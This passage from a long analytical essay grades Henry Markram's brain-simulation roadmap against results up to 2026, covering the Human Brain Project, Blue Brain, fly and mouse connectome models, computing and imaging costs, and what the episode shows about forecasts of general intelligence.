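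In 2026 the managers of EBRAINS asked neuroscientists around the world what it should do next, and spent two days discussing 139 proposals. According to The Scientist's *EBRAINS Crowdsources the Future of European Neuroscience*, they planned to apply to the Commission in June for another €32 million, which Amunts said could not cover everything. They also hoped for money from national governments and programmes outside Europe. Jirsa, now the chief scientific officer, said that the Commission's calls for funding ran only until 2029.

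Unlike the HBP, EBRAINS has no overarching goal. Its managers can therefore add whatever tools neuroscientists ask for, but the lack of such a goal also makes it harder to raise money. Jirsa acknowledged that the benefits of making neuroscience easier are less obvious to funders.

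## The roadmap checked against 2026, and why it stalled

Markram's June 2012 roadmap promised ever larger models on fixed dates, and an exaflop computer to run the last of them. The final date was 2023, so anyone can now grade the whole series against the four readings from the first section: the right number of neurons (reading 1), cells and wiring that match measured biology (reading 2), brain-like behaviour (reading 3) and a mind (reading 4). For the smaller models, reading 1 means as many neurons as the tissue or brain named in the roadmap.

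Two simulations by other teams come closest to the larger targets. *Digital Twin Brain* (August 2023) introduced a platform on which Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion point neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses. According to Feng and colleagues, in November 2025 Kuriyama and colleagues presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses.

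| Milestone | Promised | Nearest thing achieved | Achieved | Level of detail | Readings met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical column, 10,000 neurons | 2008 | Blue Brain's first column | November 2007 | detailed neurons | 1, and 2 in part |
| 100 columns, 1 million neurons | 2011 | Blue Brain's 100 connected columns | by early 2012 | detailed neurons | 1, and 2 in part |
| Complete rodent brain | 2014 | mouse cortex on Fugaku, 9 million neurons | November 2025 | detailed neurons | 2 in part |
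| Complete human brain | 2019 (TED talk), 2023 (roadmap) | Digital Twin Brain, 86 billion neurons | August 2023 | point neurons | 1, and 2 only at the scale of brain scans |
| Exaflop computer | around 2020 | Frontier, in Tennessee | May 2022 | – | – |

The simulations of one column and of 100 columns arrived on time or nearly so. Both reproduced tissue that Markram's laboratory had spent years measuring. The roadmap failed at the rodent brain, the first step that required data on regions his laboratory had not measured. Eleven years after the rodent-brain deadline, the best detailed simulation has about 13% as many neurons as a mouse brain and less than 5% as many as a rat brain.

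The record looks much better by neuron count alone. IBM's cat-scale network of 2009 had more neurons than a rat, and its network of 2012 had more than a human. The Digital Twin Brain appeared within the roadmap's final year, but it uses the kind of neuron that Markram had dismissed when IBM used it. The largest model with detailed neurons discussed here is the Fugaku model, which has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain.

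### The verdicts of 2019

The deadline Henry Markram set in his TED talk passed on 22 July 2019. That day, The Atlantic published *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*, in which Ed Yong wrote that Markram "did not succeed."

The neuroscientists Yong interviewed objected more to the aim than to the delay. Grace Lindsay, who was writing a book about models of the brain, asked what anyone would learn from having a brain in a computer when they already had one in a skull. Anne Churchland of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory simulated networks of neurons to study how brains combine sight and sound. She said she could do that with hundreds of thousands of neurons and did not see what 70 billion would add.

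Lindsay also thought the plan was circular. Researchers were supposed to test their ideas on the simulation, but those ideas would have to be very advanced already for anyone to build it. Markram had already answered this in 2012, when he wrote that the simulator would hold what was known and that its predictions would show where to experiment next. Blue Brain's 2015 circuit gives him some support, since its simulated switch at low calcium led to an experiment on real slices that confirmed it. But that circuit drew on about twenty years of measurements of a single region, so Lindsay's objection still holds for a whole brain.

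Members of the Human Brain Project (HBP) had recently defended large simulations by comparing them with weather forecasts, which combine the physics of small areas into a prediction for the whole globe. Adrienne Fairhall, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington with a background in physics, rejected the comparison. She said that a brain takes in information about the world and moves a body, so simulating the tissue alone would not show what the tissue is for. The comparison is also weak because forecasters find out the next day whether they were right.

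Other reactions were harsher. The blog Psybertron collected some from Twitter, where the science writer Philip Ball, who had been involved in one of the rival proposals, called the choice of the project as a Flagship "simply bizarre". The biologist Michael Eisen suggested that "maybe we shouldn't give out $1b grants based on TED talks". That is unfair to the Commission, which had required a full proposal and a year of preparation, though the talk had made the idea famous.

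Markram told Yong that, despite the TED talk, he had never meant the simulation to do much. He said he had not set out to build an artificial intelligence or pass a Turing test, but wanted a test bed where scientists could test hypotheses without experimenting on animals. This fits what he told National Geographic in 2013, but not the talking hologram. The most likely explanation is that he had both aims at different times and played down the more ambitious one after it failed.

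He blamed the delay on "political resistance (non-scientific)", which he said had slowed the project considerably but would not stop it. He gave no new date, but pointed to the 140 people still working at Blue Brain, good reviews from five outside experts and an "exponentially increasing" ability to model larger regions.

The claim of exponential growth was accurate for Blue Brain's largest published circuit, which grew from 31,000 neurons in 2015 to 4.2 million in 2023, doubling about every 14 months. At that pace it would have reached 86 billion neurons around 2040. But the project closed in 2024, and its growth had come from extending one kind of tissue. In 2023 Markram still saw the obstacle as political, saying in a Nature feature reprinted by Scientific American that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

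### What the newest models have been tested on

The most convincing whole-brain model today is of the fruit fly, which was never on the roadmap. In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons in electron microscope images, and people then spent about 33 working years correcting its mistakes.

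Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a network of about 127,400 point neurons, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and used the predicted transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits. The only free parameter, shared across the whole brain, was the effect of a single synapse on the receiving cell's voltage. They chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made a feeding motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum.

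They then compared the model's predictions with experiments on real flies. Some experiments recorded neurons, some silenced them, and some switched them on with light to see whether the fly would feed or groom. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases. This is strong evidence for part of reading 3, because most of the predictions did not depend on data used in the fitting. But the tests covered only a few circuits that biologists already understood fairly well, and the model's neurons stay silent until stimulated. Shiu is also an author of the survey that describes the result.

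Another group, led by Janne Lappalainen, modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. The researchers knew the wiring but not the strengths of the connections, so they kept the wiring fixed and trained the network to detect motion in film clips. The trained network reproduced known properties of the fly's motion-detecting cells. This depended heavily on the correct wiring and the correct division into excitatory and inhibitory synapses.

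The best measured wiring in a mammal comes from a consortium called MICrONS, which mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal, for close to 20 hours in total. Modellers need data on both structure and activity from one animal to learn how the two relate, and such data are very rare. The project began in 2016, published its main results in 2025 and covered 0.2% of the mouse's brain. By January 2025, people had corrected the reconstructions of only about 1,700 axons.

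The detailed mouse cortex on Fugaku has so far been notable mainly as a feat of computing. Feng and colleagues cite it for running at an estimated 7.3 petaflops on 145,728 of the machine's nodes, or individual computers. A smaller model from the Allen Institute in Seattle went through more biological tests. It has about 52,000 detailed neurons from the mouse's visual cortex, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons, and receives simulated input from the eye. The researchers compared its responses to moving stripes with recordings from living mice. Independent experiments later confirmed some of the model's predictions about the wiring.

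At the human scale, the tests are much weaker:

- A Japanese group simulated a human-sized cerebellum in 2021, with 68 billion point neurons. It tested the model on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. The main output cells fired 50 to 80 times a second, and animal studies have found anything from 20 to 100.
- Lu's team adjusted the Digital Twin Brain until its activity resembled brain scans of people rating pictures. Across the cortex, the correlation with the scans was 0.75. After further training, the model's output also correlated with the people's emotional ratings, at about 0.66.
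- Feng's group did not score the activity of CerebroSim, its human-sized network of point neurons, against recordings from a person.

The Digital Twin Brain was fitted to the scans, so its match to them mostly shows that the fitting worked. Each point in a scan also averages hundreds of thousands of neurons, so networks with quite different wiring could match it equally well.

### Was computing the obstacle?

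Markram expected exaflop machines around 2020, and Frontier, the first to reach an exaflop on the standard benchmark, came about two years later. This was one of the more accurate forecasts in his roadmap, and the two-year delay cannot explain why the simulated rodent brain due in 2014 was not finished.

LineShine, the machine that ran CerebroSim, has a peak speed of about 2.7 exaflops. CerebroSim used four-fifths of the machine and sustained 0.024 exaflops, about 1% of what those nodes can do. Simulating a network of point neurons takes little arithmetic, and the program spends much of its time fetching synapses from scattered places in memory and sending spikes between nodes. The messages averaged 357 bytes, but the links between nodes are efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes.

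An earlier section estimated that an exaflop machine at peak speed would need 140 to 250 seconds to simulate one second of a human brain in detailed neurons. At 1% of peak, that becomes four to seven hours. Simulating detailed neurons takes more arithmetic per item of data fetched, so it might reach a higher share of peak, but the Fugaku run suggests that it would still need enormous computing power. Simulating 86 billion of that run's neurons at the same speed would take a sustained 70 exaflops, nearly 3,000 times what CerebroSim achieved.

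Memory is just as short. LineShine has about 13 petabytes, and Markram estimated in 2008 that simulating a human brain would need 500. Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and the links between processors the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw speed. CerebroSim avoids the problem by not storing its synapses, which works only because they never change.

Limited computing power therefore explains why nobody has run the human brain simulation that Markram described, but not why existing simulations do so little. Networks of point neurons reached the size of a human brain years ago without behaving like one, while the fly model, which has passed the best tests, fits on a single graphics processor.

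### What it would cost to measure the wiring

Zanichelli and colleagues give enough figures to estimate the price of a connectome by electron microscopy. To follow the thinnest axons and see the synapses, researchers need images with a resolution of about 10 to 20 nanometres. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁵ points.

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, record 100 to 200 million points a second. At the higher rate, scanning a cubic millimetre takes 58 days. An hour on one of these microscopes costs between $1,000 and $5,000. The table scales these numbers to a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

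| | 1 cubic millimetre | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on one microscope | 58 days | 79 years | 190,000 years |
| Microscopes needed to finish in ten years | 1 | 8 | 19,000 |
| Cost of imaging | $1.4–6.9 million | $0.7–3.5 billion | $1.7–8.3 trillion |
| Raw data at two bytes a point | 2 petabytes | 1,000 petabytes | 2.4 million petabytes |

Imaging at 20 nanometres would divide every figure by eight, and a large programme would presumably pay less per hour. A mouse connectome then looks expensive but feasible, though a human one would still be far out of reach. The HBP's entire €607 million would not have paid for imaging one mouse brain at 10 nanometres.

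After imaging, people have to correct the software's tracing of the neurons. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex published in 2024, experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron and had finished 104 of about 16,000 cells when the data were released. At that rate, correcting a mouse's 70 million neurons would take more than 120,000 working years. Newer software makes far fewer mistakes, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it can reduce the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. Other groups are trying to avoid the problem by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins, so that software can match up pieces of the same neuron when the tracing breaks.

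Markram was therefore right that nobody could measure a mammal's wiring within his ten years, and his plan to predict it was a reasonable response. Blue Brain's later comparison with a real connectome showed that the prediction partly worked. Yves Frégnac, who had criticised the HBP in 2014, wrote in 2021 that the method produced only possible, statistically realistic connectomes. Models of the fly's brain suggest how this may limit a simulation. Before FlyWire, two groups estimated the fly's connections from the positions and shapes of about 15% of its neurons, and their models could predict little about particular cells or circuits.

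### What the images leave out

Even a perfect connectome would not be enough to simulate a brain. Electron microscope images show which cells touch and how large their synapses are, but little about receptors, ion channels or the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. These determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a cell fires.

Researchers switched on neurons in the roundworm's head with light, one after another, and watched the rest, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because some neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside synapses. The worm's connectome, available since 1986, had not revealed this.

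Researchers can fill in the missing values for a small animal by recording and stimulating most of its neurons, but they can't do this in a mammal. The largest recordings from a mouse follow about a million neurons in the upper cortex, roughly 1.4% of the neurons in its brain, at only two images a second. Light scatters in brain tissue, which limits the microscopes used for these recordings to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The missing values for a mammal would therefore have to be inferred from structure, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

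The fly model, however, did well with one fitted number, no measured ion channels and very crude chemistry, so many of the missing details may not matter for simple reflexes. It is not known whether they matter for memory or planning.

### No agreed test

Blue Brain's critics had said for years that the project had no criterion for success. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the field still lacks standard criteria. Tests that score a model's predictions of recorded activity exist for zebrafish and for parts of the mouse's sensory system, but not for a whole mammalian brain.

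The Allen Institute's model shows that a simulation can match one measurement of the brain and fail to match another. It reproduced the firing rates of real neurons in several ways, but a later study found that it got the pattern of currents flowing in and out of the cells at each depth of the cortex wrong. To correct this, the researchers had to change the strengths of connections and add feedback from other areas.

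Prediction alone is not a sufficient test either. In 2025 Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films and reproduced their preferences for certain angles and positions, although it had no ion channels, spikes or measured wiring. A simulation that copies biology has to do more, such as predict the effect of silencing a group of cells, as the fly model did.

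Because there was no test, a group could expand its model from one column to a hundred without finding out whether the column worked. This probably helped the roadmap look more successful than it was.

### Learning, a body and development

No model of a whole mammalian brain has reached Markram's 2012 litmus test, a virtual body in a virtual environment. Detailed simulated fly bodies can walk, groom and fly, but artificial neural networks control most of their movements. One simulated fly is a partial exception, because it follows another fly with the help of Lappalainen's model of the visual system.

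The human-scale simulations don't learn. Feng and colleagues left out changes in the synapses because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set the rules for them across a whole brain. Development is even harder to simulate, because researchers can map a brain only once, after death, and have no reliable way to track how its wiring changes over a lifetime.

None of this caused the roadmap to stall, since the project never got far enough for it to matter. But it would have limited what the promised simulation could do, even if it had arrived on time. A simulated brain of the right size, with fixed random wiring and no senses, could not have spoken meaningfully to a TED audience.

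### Leadership and money

Markram's explanation is that opponents slowed him down. But his removal from power cannot have caused the failure to deliver the rodent brain by 2014. The HBP had started only in October 2013, and its board did not remove him until February 2015.

Blue Brain kept its founder, its Swiss funding and its method until the end of 2024, while the HBP changed all three. Yet Blue Brain missed the same milestone as the HBP and did not publish a simulation of activity in a whole mouse brain.

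The HBP received about half of its planned budget and spent it on many things besides simulation. A larger budget could have paid for more measurements, but it is hard to see how even the full €1.19 billion would have produced a simulated human brain by 2023. The imaging alone would cost more than a thousand times that sum, according to the table above, and the microscopes available during most of the project were slower than today's.

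The best-supported explanation for the stall is missing data, both on the brain's wiring and on the properties that the wiring does not show. Limited computing power is the next best, but only because Markram insisted on detailed neurons. The quarrels and the shortage of money probably delayed the project by some years and lost it some goodwill, but they are a poor explanation for the rest of the shortfall.

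### How the 2014 objections held up

The objection that researchers had no connectome to constrain the simulation has held up best. Zanichelli and colleagues still described brain models as severely short of data in 2025, and the only simulation of a whole adult brain that has passed many tests is of the fly's, whose connectome has been mapped. Peter Dayan was also right to call a simulation of the human brain "radically premature".

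In 2012, Kevan Martin forecast that ten years would produce models of a handful of rodent brain regions at most. His forecast deserves particular credit because it was specific. By the time Blue Brain closed, its detailed models covered the part of the rat's cortex that handles touch, a region of the rat's hippocampus and part of the mouse's thalamus.

The complaint that the HBP had no hypothesis to test has a more mixed record. Critics were right that a simulation without a question is hard to judge. But Shiu's group also simulated a whole brain instead of one chosen circuit, and their general-purpose model made predictions that experimenters could check, including that a type of taste neuron whose role had been unclear inhibits feeding. Building a model before choosing a question can work if the measurements are good enough.

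Some of the fears did not come true. Frégnac and Laurent had warned that a boycott could leave the HBP's databases empty, but the boycott faded after the reforms, and EBRAINS held more than a thousand datasets by 2023. The researcher in Zurich who expected the broken promise to damage the whole field has also been too pessimistic so far. The Commission kept funding EBRAINS, though at a lower rate, and China started its own national brain project in 2021.

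## What the episode shows about neuroscientists' forecasts of general intelligence

The dates Henry Markram missed were for a simulated brain, though many listeners took them as forecasts of a thinking machine. How strongly his failure suggests that neuroscientists are poor judges of when general intelligence will arrive depends on what he and others forecast.

### Three separate questions

The dispute over brain simulation mixed up three questions:

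- When will somebody simulate a human brain?
- Is simulating a brain the way to build general intelligence?
- When will general intelligence arrive?

When a human brain will be simulated and when general intelligence will arrive are largely independent questions. A simulated brain could run for years without showing any intelligence, as the human-sized networks of point neurons do now. General intelligence could also arrive by a route that has little to do with simulation, so someone could be badly wrong about simulated brains and still be right about AI.

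| Question | Markram | Human Brain Project's official documents | Neuroscientists who objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will somebody simulate a human brain? | 2019, later 2023 | "ultimately" | not within ten years; most gave no date |
| Is simulation the way to general intelligence? | perhaps in 2006; not his aim in 2013 and 2019; yes in 2025 | brain models would lead to intelligent robots | mostly silent |
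| When will general intelligence arrive? | by implication, around 2019 | no date | no date |

The dates Markram gave passed without a simulated human brain, unless a network of point neurons counts as one. The project's official documents set no date. The critics were right that ten years was too short.

In its 2010 proposal, the Human Brain Project team wrote that no robot could match the cognition of even simple animals, and that doing so "would require a brain or brain-like system". They planned to connect detailed brain models to robots, study the abilities that emerged, and then simplify the models while keeping those abilities. By 2023 the project had only partly connected its robots to its brain models, so it never properly tested this plan.

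Unlike other sceptics, Eugene Izhikevich addressed the route to general intelligence when he backed other technologies over simulation in 2013. His forecast has looked more accurate every year since, though no machine yet does everything a brain does.

Hardly anyone in the dispute said when general intelligence would arrive. Markram was the only neuroscientist to imply a forecast, with his remark about a talking hologram, and he later denied that he had ever set out to build an AI.

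### What other forecasters expected

A year before the TED talk, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) tried much more carefully to predict when a human brain could be simulated, in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Anders Sandberg had trained in computational neuroscience, and Nick Bostrom is a philosopher. At an Oxford workshop in May 2007, they informally asked experts how much detail an emulation would need. Most answers fell between a network of point neurons and a network of detailed neurons that also tracks the chemicals inside each cell.

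For each level of detail, they estimated the computing power needed and projected when a given sum would buy it. They used a fast trend, based on the price of supercomputers, and a slow one, based on ordinary computers. Each range in the table runs from the fast-trend date to the slow-trend date. For the billion-dollar dates, their rule is to subtract 11.1 years from the fast-trend date and 19.1 from the slow-trend date.

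| Level of detail | Operations a second | Earliest date for $1 million | Earliest date for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| Detailed neurons | 10²² | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| Detailed neurons with their chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 |

These are the earliest dates the hardware could be ready, assuming that scanning and modelling keep up. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if simulating neurons in detail were enough, emulating a human brain should be possible before mid-century, and emulating the brains of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

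The slow trend has held up well so far. It implied that a billion-dollar project could afford an exaflop machine by 2023, and Frontier, which cost several hundred million dollars, reached that speed in 2022. The fast trend was too optimistic from the start. An exaflop machine should have been affordable by 2008 on that trend, but the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos ran at 1.7 petaflops that year, about 600 times slower.

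Markram's date of 2023 for simulating a complete brain with detailed neurons was close to the earliest end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, but he expected to need only an exaflop of computing power, 10,000 times less than they did. Two differences explain most of this gap. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron, 25 times as many as Blue Brain used in 2008. They also wanted the simulation to run in real time, whereas an exaflop machine would simulate Blue Brain's kind of neuron at least 140 times slower than real time.

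AI researchers had mixed views on whether emulation mattered at all. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013, when the HBP was competing for its funding. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. About 170 of the 549 people contacted replied, and each could choose several approaches.

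| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms that computational neuroscientists discover | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| Whole-brain emulation | 29.0% |

Most of the 29% who chose emulation had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence. Among the respondents from those conferences, 46% chose it, and they cast about two-thirds of all the votes for it. None of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors chose it. The respondents' median date for an even chance of such a machine was 2040, and Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave.

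Only three respondents named biology, physiology or neuroscience as their home discipline, so the survey mainly shows how AI researchers viewed brain emulation. It provides almost no evidence of what neuroscientists thought of AI.

Müller and Bostrom also published results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 89 people said when they expected researchers to understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Twelve per cent expected this within ten years and 6% thought they already did, while 21% answered "never". Only a minority therefore shared Markram's ten-year forecast from the same year, but he believed that a simulation could come before the understanding.

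Forecasters who wrote specifically about emulation generally expected it to take decades. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it would not succeed within the next decade or so because several technologies it needed did not exist yet. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013), in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, thought it would most likely arrive within fifty years. They considered developing tiny probes to collect data inside living brains one of the two biggest uncertainties. Sandberg later gave 2064 as his median date, according to the FAQ *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* All these forecasts except Bostrom's are still open.

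### The record of AI predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, dating back to the 1950s. About 36% of them placed it 16 to 25 years after the prediction. A popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far away to embarrass them during their career. Markram deserves some credit for choosing a shorter deadline, one he could still be held to when it passed.

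Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, was a mistake, so it is not evidence that expertise is useless for forecasting AI. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

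When Armstrong sorted the predictions by type of predictor, 54% of those by researchers in artificial general intelligence were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but they fit the split in Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the people most committed to general AI were the most hopeful about emulation. Markram's commitment to his project may explain his optimism better than his training in neuroscience does.

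Armstrong and Sotala distinguished forecasts of "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, from forecasts of insight. People can predict fairly well how long hard work will take, but nobody knows when a new idea will come. In their view, a forecast based on grind is credible only if the forecaster shows that AI needs no new insight. They found that many forecasters skipped this step, and named Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap as one of the few convincing cases.

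Markram's experience weakens that case. He too believed the remaining work was mostly measurement and computing, but he could not say how much of it there was, because nobody knew which details a simulation could leave out. Finding that out may take an insight. Sandberg and Bostrom did acknowledge that they were assuming "scale separation", meaning that below some level of detail the brain's workings no longer affect what it does. They wrote that emulation would be infeasible if no such level existed.

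### Testing the proposed lessons

Perhaps Markram was an expert on the wrong thing. He knew how neurons connect, but his forecast depended on how fast people could collect data and build machines. Armstrong and Sotala summarised research showing that experts do well at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, and badly at unique tasks without it. Markram's team got quick feedback when it fitted a model neuron to a recording, but no one had simulated a whole mammalian brain, so he had no earlier attempts to learn from. Armstrong and Sotala add that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, as long as they are not directly involved in it.

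This explanation only partly fits Markram's record. His forecast of an exaflop computer, which lay outside his field, was off by only about two years. His forecast of a rodent brain was far worse, although it depended on measuring neurons, something few people knew more about. Kevan Martin, whose forecast of a handful of brain regions proved right, was also a neuroscientist. Markram seems to have had the relevant knowledge but to have assumed that the rest of the brain would go as smoothly as the first column.

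Another proposed lesson is that Markram measured progress by the size of a model, as in his 2012 chart, which counted neurons. Size may still matter. Markus Diesmann's team at the Jülich research centre plans a human-scale simulation on JUPITER, Europe's first exaflop supercomputer. The team has shown that JUPITER can run a network of point neurons as large as the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. According to Antena 3's *Oamenii de știință se pregătesc să simuleze creierul uman*, a Romanian report based on New Scientist, Diesmann argued that large networks can do things that small ones cannot. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex replied that simulating a network the size of a brain is not the same as simulating a brain.

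Language models give Diesmann's argument some support, because they gained new abilities as their makers enlarged them. But those makers also trained each model and tested it on tasks, so they could see whether the extra size helped. Blue Brain's circuits performed no task, so its researchers had no such way to tell whether adding neurons brought the circuits closer to behaving like a brain.

The ten-year claim was older than the Flagship competition, and the team's proposals left the date out, so it is hard to blame the competition for rewarding short dates. Its fault was rewarding ambitious goals. It may also have helped the ten-year figure persist, since a Flagship could last ten years and Markram's later date of 2023 depended on the grant.

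A better-founded complaint is that the forecast lacked a resolution criterion, an observable result fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true. The HBP's 2010 proposal contained a "litmus test for success", which was to compare the properties of model neurons, circuits and brains with experimental data. But the team did not say how close the match had to be, or by when. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale was more specific. It requires a "functional brain emulation" to produce a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or waking. The next level requires the full range of the species' behaviour and its capacity to learn.

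Markram could have promised, for example, that by July 2019 a simulation of at least 80 billion detailed neurons would produce sleeping and waking activity that independent experts could not tell apart from recordings of a person. This wording would not have made his forecast more accurate, and the TED promise was already clear enough for journalists to declare it a failure on the day it fell due. The main benefit would have been an earlier warning, because a test for the rodent brain due in 2014 would have shown the Commission that the roadmap was failing before it paid for most of the project. The wording of the test also matters, because the 2023 forecast came true if judged only by the number of neurons.

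People had good reason to treat Markram's dates as forecasts, because he repeated the short ones to journalists without the warnings he had attached in 2006, and he published a chart with a year for every stage. Those earlier warnings give some support to the view that his TED talk presented a vision and shouldn't be graded as a forecast. If Markram never really believed the ten-year date, though, his failure to meet it is weak evidence about how well neuroscientists forecast.

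### Were the critics experts or just cautious?

Someone who dismisses every promise of a revolutionary technology within ten years will usually be right, even if they know nothing about the technology. The critics' correct prediction that the project would miss its date is therefore weak evidence of their expertise. An anonymous blogger made the same prediction in August 2009 from computing trends alone, although computers turned out not to be the main obstacle.

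The reasons the critics gave are better evidence, because general caution would not have produced them. Martin predicted roughly how many brain regions anyone could measure. Peter Dayan objected that researchers did not know enough about the brain to know what to simulate, and this is still unresolved. Sebastian Seung doubted that the overlap of neurons' branches could predict the wiring, and Blue Brain's later comparison with a real connectome partly confirmed his doubt.

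Expertise did not keep every neuroscientist skeptical. Terry Sejnowski was a harsh critic at first but had become more hopeful by 2010. The critics misjudged some matters outside neuroscience, such as how much a boycott would damage the project's databases. Still, their knowledge of the field helped them see why the project would struggle, though they could have doubted the ten-year deadline without it.

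The episode does not show how well the critics would have forecast general intelligence, because they did not try to forecast it. Being good at judging how long it takes to measure a mouse's brain does not obviously help someone predict what a trained network will do.

### What one famous case can prove

The ten-year promise is famous partly because it failed so publicly, which makes it a poor sample of neuroscientists' forecasts. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter against the project built on it, even if few of them objected to the date itself. AI researchers have also made many failed forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala's database contains 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI, most of them from before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014)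 examines five well-known cases, starting with the Dartmouth conference that launched AI research in 1956, and none of them came from a neuroscientist.

Dharmendra Modha, a computer scientist, was working on the same problem at the same time as Markram. His forecast for 2019 also failed, although its goal was much easier. This suggests that extrapolating from supercomputers misled both neuroscientists and computer scientists.

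To show that neuroscientists are worse than other experts at forecasting general intelligence, somebody would have to compare many dated forecasts from both groups. Müller and Bostrom's three respondents are far too few. Markram's case supports only the narrower claim that deep knowledge of neurons, a large budget and official backing did not make a ten-year forecast reliable.

### How AI developed instead

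Markram had expected his computer to be talking by 2018. Computers began to hold fluent conversations a few years after that, but the programs were language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text. Rambler's *Ученые воспроизвели кору головного мозга на компьютере*, a Russian report on the mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku, explains how AI models differ from brain simulations. Developers choose the structure of an AI model for efficiency and train it to produce a particular result, whereas the builders of a brain simulation try to reproduce the biology even when this is expensive and has no practical use.

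Neuroscience did contribute to these systems. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) uses David Sussillo's account to describe how the two fields began together and then separated. Each unit of an artificial neural network is a drastically simplified neuron that adds up its inputs, weighted by connection strength, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network learns as a training program changes those strengths, an idea that owes much to research on synapses. The layered networks that first made computers good at recognising images also borrowed from studies of the visual cortex.

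Seung called this simple account of a neuron the "weighted voting model". In the book excerpt that Scientific American published, he wrote that there was plenty of evidence that the model describes many neurons well, though it fails badly for some. AI therefore took from neuroscience the kind of simplification that Markram rejected, and researchers used training to make up for the missing biology.

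This shows that machines could acquire many abilities, including conversation, without a brain simulation, though it does not prove that such a simulation could never be intelligent. Researchers now tend to expect that the first general intelligence will not be a brain emulation, according to the FAQ that gives Sandberg's median date.

### The promises still being made

Markram has returned to the idea that brain simulation leads to general intelligence. inait (2025), a Swiss company he co-founded and chairs, announced on 18 March 2025 that it would work with Microsoft to develop and sell AI "based on digital brains". According to the announcement, which Microsoft (2025) also published, the technology learns from experience, understands cause and effect, and moves "towards adaptive general intelligence". Markram said that after two decades of research the company had digital copies of brains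 and knew how to teach them. Adir Ron, a Microsoft manager, spoke of digital brains "capable of true cognition".

Inait's first products are to be trading algorithms, risk management tools, financial advice and more adaptable factory robots. BiopharmaTrend reported that the company was also working on health assistants, self-driving vehicles and games. The Decoder's *Human Brain Project founder develops 'digital brains' with Microsoft* reported that the technology should use less energy than conventional AI. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that the technology builds on 18 million lines of code from Markram's research, which had focused mainly on the mouse brain.

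Markram argues that ordinary AI only finds correlations in data, whereas a brain learns how the world works. In its announcement, inait gave no test results, comparison with other AI systems or date for general intelligence. Blue Brain's published circuits did not perform tasks, and its 2015 circuit could not learn. If inait's digital brains have true cognition, the company must have made a very large unpublished advance. That is possible, since companies often keep such work private, but Microsoft's willingness to sell the products on its cloud service does not show that it happened.

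On the same day, the Open Brain Institute opened as inait's partner for access to digital brains. Markram said at its launch that the brain is "the only known system that exhibits true generalized intelligence". Even if he is right, that shows only that a physical system can have general intelligence, not that copying the brain is the best way to build it. Trained networks already do many things that people once thought would need a brain.

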